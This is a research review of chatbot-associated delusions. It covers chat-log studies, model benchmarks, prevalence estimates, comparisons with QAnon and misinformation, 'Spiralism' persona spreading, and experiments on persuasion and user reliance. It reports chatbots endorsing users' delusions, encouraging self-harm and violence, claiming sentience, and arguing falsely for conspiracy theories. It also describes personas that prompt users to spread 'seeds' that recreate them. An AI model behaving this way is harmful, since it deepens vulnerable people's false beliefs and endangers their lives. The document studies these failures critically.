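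The 19 users wrote 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and one user died by suicide. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. Users also wrote 82 messages about violence towards others, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

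Moore and colleagues had too many messages to code by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It rated each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code. For most codes, a rating of 7 or more counted as a fit; for codes about harm, the threshold was 9. The researchers then checked 560 messages, half of which the model had marked as fitting a code. Three people judged each message without seeing the model's label, and the label matched the majority's judgment 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 between the model and the majority. It was only 0.613 among the people themselves, so it was often unclear whether a message fitted a code.

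Two researchers also read every user message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent. The model may have been just as unreliable on some other codes, whose percentages nobody corrected this way.

In the logs, chatbots joined in users' delusions and kept doing so over thousands of messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. We can't use the logs to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because they come from users who already believed a chatbot had harmed them. All 19 users showed signs of delusions because the researchers left out logs without them. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter everyone else.

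*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same users' logs to study who was influencing whom. A statistical model in which influence runs both ways fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot has no effect on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but this faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. Over whole conversations, the largest total effect was that of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones. Users therefore tended to start the delusional passages, which chatbots then tended to prolong.

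Half of the chatbot's effect on the user faded in less than one turn, but the effects built up because the messages came so close together. Of the chatbots' messages, 28.6% endorsed a delusion.

This result doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. The method tests whether one side's messages help to predict the other's, and something outside the conversation could affect both. For example, a man who sleeps less every night might become more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot's replies might change in response to his messages. An experiment could settle this, but researchers would have to try to make people delusional.

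### How newer models respond

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 users. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of about 20 messages each. At each user message, the model being tested received the conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed a particular behavior. The study covered 16 behaviors. The conversation then continued as it originally had, without the tested model's reply.

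The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behavior. "Delusional content" includes endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or to have abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking about an awakening.

| Model | Delusional content | Encouraging or enabling harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 9% |
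| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 0% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better on the second attempt because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Almost any new reply would look like an improvement. Comparing GPT-4o's 50% with GPT-5.4's 16% is a fairer measure of progress, and the drop is still large.

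Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, produced delusional content only 32% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 presented itself as having a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that rarely produces delusional content can still respond badly to people in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had one of the lowest rates of delusional content, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies in which the researchers looked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

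These figures probably make the models look safer than they are in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But a model that disagreed at the start might have kept a real conversation from going so far, which the test could not measure. The test also came out in August 2026, before the current leading models.

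### How common AI delusions are

Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog, who did not know the topic beforehand. He asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their coworkers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people:

77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

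Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people per year.

Of the 60 people whose cases he could classify, 19 had a history of psychotic illness, and another 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic without any known risk factor. If "AI psychosis" means only cases like these six, the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000 per year.

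Alexander tested the method by also asking about identical twins and people named Michael. The resulting estimates were 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%, so his assumption about 150 people seems reasonable. But people may not know about a friend's delusion as reliably as they know a friend's name. His readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. The strict estimate is especially weak because it rests on second-hand descriptions of six people, some of whom may have had a psychiatric history that their friends didn't know about. Alexander offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

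In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That weekly share is seven times Alexander's loose estimate for a whole year.

The two estimates are compatible because they count different people. OpenAI's includes everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. About 3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill for reasons unrelated to it. Neither estimate measures how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

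### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

A chatbot could cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen one that had already begun, or merely give that delusion its subject.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A classic paper from 1919 described a patient who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires that ran to the bed. The machine was imaginary, so it can't have caused the illness. Perhaps someone who now believes that a chatbot is sending her secret messages would once have believed it of the radio. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply to her and agree that the messages are real.

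There is more evidence that chatbots make existing delusions worse. Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health (Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes the study). Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. The group also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for instance to feel less lonely.

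Østergaard says the 38 patients are a small fraction of the real number, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. He may be right, but a more serious limitation is that the records can show that a patient's delusions grew while she was using ChatGPT, not that they would have grown less without it.

Case reports have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who talked to a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and this became a considerable part of what he believed. According to the title, drugs caused the psychosis itself. In another published case, a woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered, but the delusion returned three months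 later after she had slept badly. By then she was using a newer version of the chatbot, which she found much harder to manipulate. Lack of sleep therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as an agreeable chatbot.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from people who knew them. They judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of these. Four reports described deaths by suicide. The researchers suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of all reports, which might suggest that chatbots often make healthy people ill.

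But these reports give little information about who was healthy beforehand. Only 32.4% included an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among users who reported for themselves, the figure was 54.7%. The reports also came through the Human Line Project, which supplied some of the chat logs too, so the two studies are not fully independent. And because so many people use chatbots, some first episodes of psychotic illness will happen during heavy use by coincidence.

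Two patterns in the reports suggest that chatbots influence delusions. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which are usually the most common kind in psychotic illness. Chatbots that tell people their ideas are historic could explain this. Also, in most cases the harm began between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the survey opened in August, when people would have remembered recent cases best.

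Alexander's theory makes it harder to separate creating a delusion from worsening one. He compares delusions to lack of sleep, which is both a symptom of mania and a trigger for it. Someone told by a chatbot that they are a genius may be too excited to sleep, then think less clearly and believe something stranger. If they are prone to mania, a small trigger could start a full episode that they might otherwise have had years later or never.

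On present evidence, chatbots probably worsen and prolong delusions in some vulnerable people. The case that they cause delusions in people with no vulnerability is much weaker. It is also uncertain how much a less agreeable chatbot would help, because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, contradicting people's delusions often doesn't work.

Better evidence may come from records of when each patient's symptoms began. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If symptoms usually came before heavy chatbot use, illness probably led people to the chatbot, though the chatbot could still have made their symptoms worse.

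## Comparison with misinformation and online movements

People get most false beliefs from other people, but someone who develops a delusion in long conversations with a chatbot is often the only person who believes it. Suppose a man posts on Facebook that celery juice lowers blood pressure so well that patients can stop taking their tablets, and a chatbot gives a woman the same bad advice. If she follows it, the harm is the same whichever source she got it from. But posts and chatbot answers reach people in different ways, and other people have different chances of stopping them.

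### False posts and false answers

A person who posts misinformation on Facebook may believe it or may be selling something. A few accounts often spread most of the misinformation. When Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2016 US election, they found that 0.1% of the users in their sample had shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sites. Readers can learn to ignore such accounts, but they can't avoid a chatbot's errors this way, because the errors come from the same source as its good answers and sound just like them.

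Readers also know that strangers on Facebook are often wrong, whereas Alexander suspects in his Astral Codex Ten post that some people treat AI as an official source. He compares this to a hoax on Soviet television in the early 1990s, in which the performance artist Sergey Kuryokhin used clips of real experts to argue, with a straight face, that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he turned into one. Viewers were used to dull, dignified state television, and by one estimate 11.3 million of them took him seriously.

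A Facebook post with medical advice is the same for everyone who reads it. A woman who takes two medicines may notice that the post doesn't cover her situation and ask her doctor. A chatbot can take both medicines into account and answer her objections one by one, so its advice can seem to fit her even when it is wrong.

A nurse who sees the post can comment that the advice is dangerous. In experiments by Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, people who saw one user correct another on social media often ended up with more accurate beliefs, so a single comment can help many readers. But a nurse will see the chatbot's answer only if the woman shares it. AI summaries in search engines are in between, because many people can get the same answer and discuss it, as they did with the advice to put glue on pizza. Privacy may also help, since it is easier to admit a mistake when nobody is watching.

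Posts spread mainly when people pass them on, which favors claims that people find interesting. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that Twitter users were 70% more likely to share false news stories than true ones, perhaps because the false ones were more novel. Chatbots can also spread dull errors, because their answers reach people without being shared. Hardly anybody would share a post with the wrong registration deadline for one district in Michigan, but a chatbot can give that deadline to voters there whenever they ask. If 100,000 people ask a question and the chatbot gets it wrong 2% of the time, it misinforms 2,000 of them.

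An AI company can sometimes stop its product from repeating a wrong answer by changing the product, whereas copies of a misleading post may circulate for years. But people who have already read the wrong answer will probably never hear about the change.

It is easier to find out who provided a chatbot's answer than who started a rumor. Someone who posts a false claim on Facebook may be anonymous or have no money, and US law usually protects Facebook from liability for the post. If victims do find the person who wrote it, though, a court can ask what he knew and why he wrote it. American courts ordered the broadcaster Alex Jones to pay well over a billion dollars for falsely claiming that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. People misled by a chatbot know which company to sue, and it usually has plenty of money. But nobody at the company lied to them, so they generally have to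 show that it was careless.

### How QAnon drew people in

Some misinformation grows into a movement. In October 2017, somebody using the name Q began posting on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and claimed to have access to government secrets. In the most common version of the theory that followed, liberal elites molest children and extract an immortality serum from their blood, while Donald Trump secretly fights them. Q said in one of the first posts that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. The movement kept growing even though the arrest never happened.

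Q posted nearly 5,000 messages, many of them strings of questions, initials and hints, and followers had to work out what they meant. Alice Marwick and William Partin studied the message boards, where followers called the hints "crumbs" and the people who put them together "bakers". The bakers linked the hints to news stories and public records, and other followers praised good finds. Marwick and Partin call the result "populist expertise", which followers build themselves and set against the knowledge of established institutions.

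Reed Berkowitz, who designs games in which players hunt for clues in real places, explained QAnon's appeal in 2020 with an incident from one of his games. Players searching a basement noticed that some scraps of wood on the floor formed an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The scraps had fallen that way by chance, but the players were so sure they had found a clue that they wouldn't leave the wall alone. A game designer tries to get players back to the real puzzle, but QAnon has no real puzzle, and Q's hints encouraged people to see clues in coincidences everywhere.

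People also tend to trust ideas they have worked out themselves. In a 2020 experiment, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people statements with one scrambled word. When people solved the anagram with a sudden "aha", they were more likely to think the statement was true, even if it was false. Solving an anagram doesn't show that the statement is true, so people seem to have mistaken the pleasure of solving it for a sign of truth.

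QAnon also offered an explanation for frightening events. Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka argued in a 2017 review that conspiracy theories attract people who want to understand what is happening, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of themselves and their group. QAnon seemed to offer all of this during the pandemic. It gave people someone to blame, promised that Trump was already dealing with the culprits, and let followers feel that they knew the truth before everyone else. But the review found little evidence that conspiracy theories satisfy these needs, and some evidence that they leave people feeling more powerless.

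Adam Enders, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues reported in 2022 that few Americans supported QAnon and that this support was fairly stable. They traced it more to antisocial traits and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories than to party or ideology.

### What chatbots share with QAnon

A man who spends weeks working with a chatbot on a theory of faster-than-light travel helps make the theory, much as a QAnon "baker" helps decode Q's posts. He will probably feel that he has discovered something. The chatbot also answers every message within seconds, whereas Q rarely answered individual followers, and other followers might ignore one person's find or prefer someone else's.

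But the man's theory is his alone, whereas QAnon had a common story that new followers could learn from old ones, and a leader of a kind in Q. A chatbot might fill the leader's role, though it can't give its user fellow believers. Shipley, in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, argues that AI can act as a charismatic figure without founding a church or gathering disciples.

Fellow believers can make a false belief more durable and more dangerous. Whenever a QAnon prediction failed, many people explained the failure away, and a follower who wanted to leave could lose friends. QAnon followers were among the crowd that attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, which none of them could have done alone. But fellow believers also set limits. Some QAnon followers thought John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in a plane crash in 1999, was still alive, and many others told them they were wrong.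 Someone alone with an agreeable chatbot has nobody to tell them that their latest idea goes too far.

### A belief shared only with a machine

Psychiatrists don't consider someone deluded just for believing in QAnon. Alexander explains that they exempt any widely held idea. A man who thinks demons are attacking him counts as deluded unless many people in his culture think the same, in which case the belief counts as part of his religion. This is partly self-protection, since no psychiatrist wants to commit people for their faith. But Alexander thinks the exemption also reflects something real, which is that most people believe what their friends believe, so strange ideas can take hold in a group whose members are mentally healthy.

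As a result, if social media lead a thousand people to the same crazy belief, it doesn't count as psychotic, but if chatbots lead each of them to a different crazy belief, those beliefs do. Alexander wonders whether this difference is meaningful or just an accounting convention. He also asks how to classify a belief shared by one person and 999 instances of ChatGPT.

He leaves both questions open. The answer depends on why the exemption makes sense. A man who believes something that everyone around him rejects probably has something wrong with the way he forms beliefs, but if his friends all believe it too, their influence explains his belief and we need not suppose that he is ill. A chatbot's agreement can explain a belief in the same way. Someone who sees hardly anyone, and whom a seemingly knowledgeable chatbot tells every day that he is right, may be reasoning normally from bad evidence.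 A strange belief is therefore weaker evidence of illness if a chatbot has been encouraging it.

QAnon's followers believed the theory before a new recruit arrived, and would have gone on believing it without him. The chatbots agree with the man because he suggested the idea, and tomorrow they might agree with another one. Even 999 of them don't necessarily count as a group, and their agreement adds almost nothing to his own opinion. They also don't discourage him as people would. Alexander points out that when someone voices a crazy idea that isn't common in their culture, other people reject it, or at least nod politely and end the conversation.

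A more informative test would be whether the man keeps his belief after the chatbot stops agreeing with him. If he gives it up, he was relying on a bad source. If he keeps it even though the source that convinced him now contradicts it, his belief is more like a delusion. Some QAnon followers would fail this test too, because they kept believing after Q's predictions failed. So the exemption doesn't show that their beliefs were any more open to evidence.

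### Spiralism

A phenomenon documented in 2025 combined solitary and shared belief. The software engineer Adele Lopez went through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, to find out how chatbots were interacting with people who seemed to have "AI psychosis". In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) concluded that psychosis was far less common than cases in which a user believed a chatbot had awakened as a particular character, or persona, and helped it spread its ideas. Because the personas wrote so much about spirals, she called them "spiral personas" and their quasi-religious ideas "Spiralism".

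The typical case began in April 2025, when a GPT-4o user reported that the AI had woken up, sometimes after the user tried a prompt that someone had posted to wake it. In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. The user stopped posting about old interests. The user and the persona now called themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic.

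By June, some users were campaigning for AI rights or starting websites. Others were spreading "seeds", prompts that produce similar personas, or "spores", which preserve one persona so that a user can revive it in another chatbot. By July, chatbots were writing nearly everything posted from their accounts, and some users were copying messages back and forth so that two personas could talk to each other. Lopez notes that the timing and order varied a lot.

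The craze began to fade in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although users protested and the company restored it within days. Some users had already recovered by then, most often because the chatbot had told them something too obviously false to believe.

This is good evidence of a pattern, since the accounts of seemingly unconnected people changed in similar ways at about the same time. Lopez found that cases surged at the start of April, which rules out a popular explanation, the late-April update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic. She suspects an earlier update, from March 27. The surge also began before April 10, when OpenAI let ChatGPT remember past conversations, a feature that users themselves often credited.

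Her evidence about who is at risk is weaker. The strongest predictors seemed to be use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But she had no comparison group, and people who post about conscious AI on Reddit may be more interested in mysticism than other chatbot users anyway. Her sample also doesn't include people who kept their persona to themselves.

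Lopez couldn't tell how much the personas shared a doctrine and how much they just returned to the same themes. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own insights, and suspected theft. A QAnon follower who heard his discovery from a stranger would probably have taken it as confirmation. A less welcome explanation for the chatbot users would have been that the chatbot was giving many people much the same text.

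TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's estimate that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That is about one for every 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate is uncertain, and some of the cases involve users of other chatbots. The organization CivAI tracked similar personas and found that about 30% went on to organize a project. Lopez had called projects "a very consistent development", perhaps because people with projects post more and are easier to find.

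The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes Spiralists who met on Reddit and Discord and worked together to spread their message. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, many of the accounts drew little or no response, and some believers seemed to be writing more for the training data of future models than for human readers. Unlike people who joined QAnon, who found a group and took their beliefs from it, Spiralists took their beliefs from a chatbot and then looked for a group.

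### Whether the personas are parasites

Lopez compares the persona to a parasite and the user to its host. The user spends time and effort on posts and seeds that produce more such personas, and the persona harms the user by reinforcing false beliefs and an inflated sense of importance. Parasites don't need to intend any of this, so the analogy can hold even if the persona intends nothing. Lopez thinks it most likely that the personas mostly came by chance to behave in ways that spread them. She doesn't rule out that some pursue aims of their own, or that they are sentient and deserve help. She also doesn't think all of them do harm, and in the cases she saw, the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

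One commenter on her post objected that this leaves out what the users believe. Someone could describe Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them gather to hear it read, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. If Spiralists believe that a conscious being needs their help, then posting on its behalf is misguided altruism, and they do it voluntarily, unlike most hosts.

Lopez replied that consent makes no difference. An ant infected with a fungus that controls its behavior might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. This defends the word "parasite" but doesn't quite answer the objection. If people post because of what they believe, changing their minds about the chatbot should stop them, and the comparison with an infected ant gives no reason to expect that.

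*Persona Parasitology* keeps the analogy but treats the parasite as a self-copying pattern of ideas that can exist in both people and models, with the persona as only a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a harmful pattern. The essay also derives predictions from biology. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should do little harm, because it needs a user who can function. A pattern that spreads by getting manifestos into training data can do more harm, because the user only has to upload the text. Distinct strains should therefore appear, and if Spiralism still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

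Later reporting doesn't support the prediction. TechRepublic mentions no distinct strains, and reports that Spiralist posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users were still choosing that model each day, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*. A pattern that could spread well by itself should have better survived the loss of one model, especially since users had already moved their personas to Gemini, Claude and other chatbots. Still, about half of the accounts Lopez recorded remained active.

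A simpler explanation is that language models can take on this character on their own and that GPT-4o did so unusually easily. Another commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. Lopez later produced similar behavior in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism appeared. A model therefore doesn't have to learn the behavior from Spiralist texts, although the user's prompts may still suggest some of it.

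### Chatbots that argue for or against conspiracy theories

A few minutes with a chatbot can change what someone thinks of a conspiracy theory, although Spiralists spent months with theirs. In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model talked with each of 3,996 people and argued for or against a conspiracy theory that person was unsure about. The typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

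| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to argue for them.

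Corrections more than reversed the harm. When the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers afterwards told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot refuted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, few people get such a correction minutes after a wrong answer.

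Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9% and made the model much less persuasive. In about 15% of these conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. But accurate claims could still mislead, because the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, as the car seller did when she mentioned the inspection but not the engine trouble. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third.

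Researchers told all these models to argue for the theories, so the experiments don't show how often chatbots argue for something false by accident. Telling a model to be accurate may not help with accidental falsehoods either. GPT-4o could drop many of its false claims when told to, so it must have had some information about which ones were false. When a model guesses an obscure person's birthday, it may have no such information.

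People's beliefs also changed more than their willingness to spread them. In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publicly support a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the case against it. After the case for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, many of the false beliefs that chatbots cause will stay private, where nobody else can correct them.

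An earlier study by the same researchers was more hopeful. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they already held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker found that nearly all of the model's sampled claims were true. The two results are consistent, because people in both studies responded to what looked like evidence, which was mostly true in the earlier study and often false in the later one.

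A chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory even when it has little evidence to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Talking to a chatbot that argued against their theory lowered their belief by about 7 points more than talking to a chatbot about something else. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

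Evidence of a lasting effect was mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious about a second attempt two months later. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about an attack on a Michigan church soon afterwards, although they scored about 3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

Other participants only read a list of the known facts, and the conversations reduced belief by about 6 points more than the list did. If a conversation can correct people better than a list of facts, it can probably also mislead them more than the man's post about celery juice.

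## What helps people trust the right answers

A good measure against misleading answers would get people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and its users accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The company then adds a warning that makes users more suspicious of every answer, and they accept only 70%, or 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. They now avoid 2 errors but reject 18 more right answers. Unless they can find those answers elsewhere, the warning is worth having only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of drug doses, but probably not of most questions.

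In many experiments, the chatbot is wrong half the time by design. There, the same warning would spare people 10 errors and make them miss 10 right answers, so it would look neutral. A measure that seems harmless in the laboratory can therefore do harm when the chatbot is usually right.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures for helping people trust the right answers, in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time on the logic questions, and answered again.

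One group saw ordinary advice. The second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with some words highlighted in red or pink because the model had given them a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that never stated its answer, or a calculation without the last step. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it contradicted their first answer.

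| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer did best and was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. But it had no such effect on the jar estimates, and with so many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a message that never changes.

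Highlighting made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 14 points less likely to follow right advice. The drop for right advice may be due to chance, but if both drops are real, highlighting prevents more mistakes than it causes only when the AI is wrong in at least 44% of its disagreements with the user. For implied answers, the threshold is about 30%. The real thresholds are higher, because many people who followed wrong advice were already wrong and lost nothing by switching.

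With the jars, leaving out the last step led many people to ignore the advice. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%.

People's confidence didn't help them either. On the logic questions, it rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice.

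*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research and finds that the evidence is weakest and most mixed for general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt. In one study it covers, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnoses.

### Explanations and links

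*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people catch errors in AI answers. The study gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Each participant saw eight answers from a fictitious AI. Half were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources.

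| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both kinds of answer. Links without explanations helped people judge the answers, making them agree more with right ones and less with wrong ones.

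Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how accurate the AI is. When half the AI's answers were wrong, people got about 53% of the questions right with links alone and 52% with links and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with links alone and 74% with both.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still got the answer wrong. Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Participants were more confident after a bare wrong answer if it had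 links below it.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, people were warier when this happened. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for the reader, but a company that can find them would do better to have the model correct the answer.

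### Saying "I'm not sure"

The way a model words its answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Such phrases help people only if the model hedges more when it is wrong than when it is right. A model that hedged everything would have the same effect as the warning that left users with 18 fewer right answers.

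Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores. Everyone could open links or search the web.

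None of the displays made people more accurate. Participants got about 66% of the questions right without any scores and between 62% and 65% with them. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%. The diagram led people to search the web less often, on 25% of questions compared with 34% without scores, and to open fewer links. Perhaps the diagram made it look as if somebody had already checked the answer.

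A likely reason for these failures is that the scores were often too low on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept this flaw because real models have it. Another problem with shading words is that a word's probability does not measure whether it is true. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities but assign a high probability to a wrong date, so the reader sees the adjective shaded red and the date unmarked. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested has the same problem.

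### What makes people check

Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that many studies combine: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Someone may doubt an answer but be too busy to check it, or check it and miss the error. A warning that makes people doubt an answer can therefore still fail at either of the later steps.

Yazan and colleagues studied who checks a chatbot's answers by having 199 people answer six questions with the help of one that was wrong half the time. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Most people were consistent, with 82 opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

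Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and an opening like "Amazing question!". Warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, but there was no clear sign that it made them check less, so making checking easier may not remove the effect of warmth.

Checking didn't reliably help either. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites conflict or mislead. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, though they may also have differed in other ways. A second AI would also help less if it had learned the same mistake as the first.

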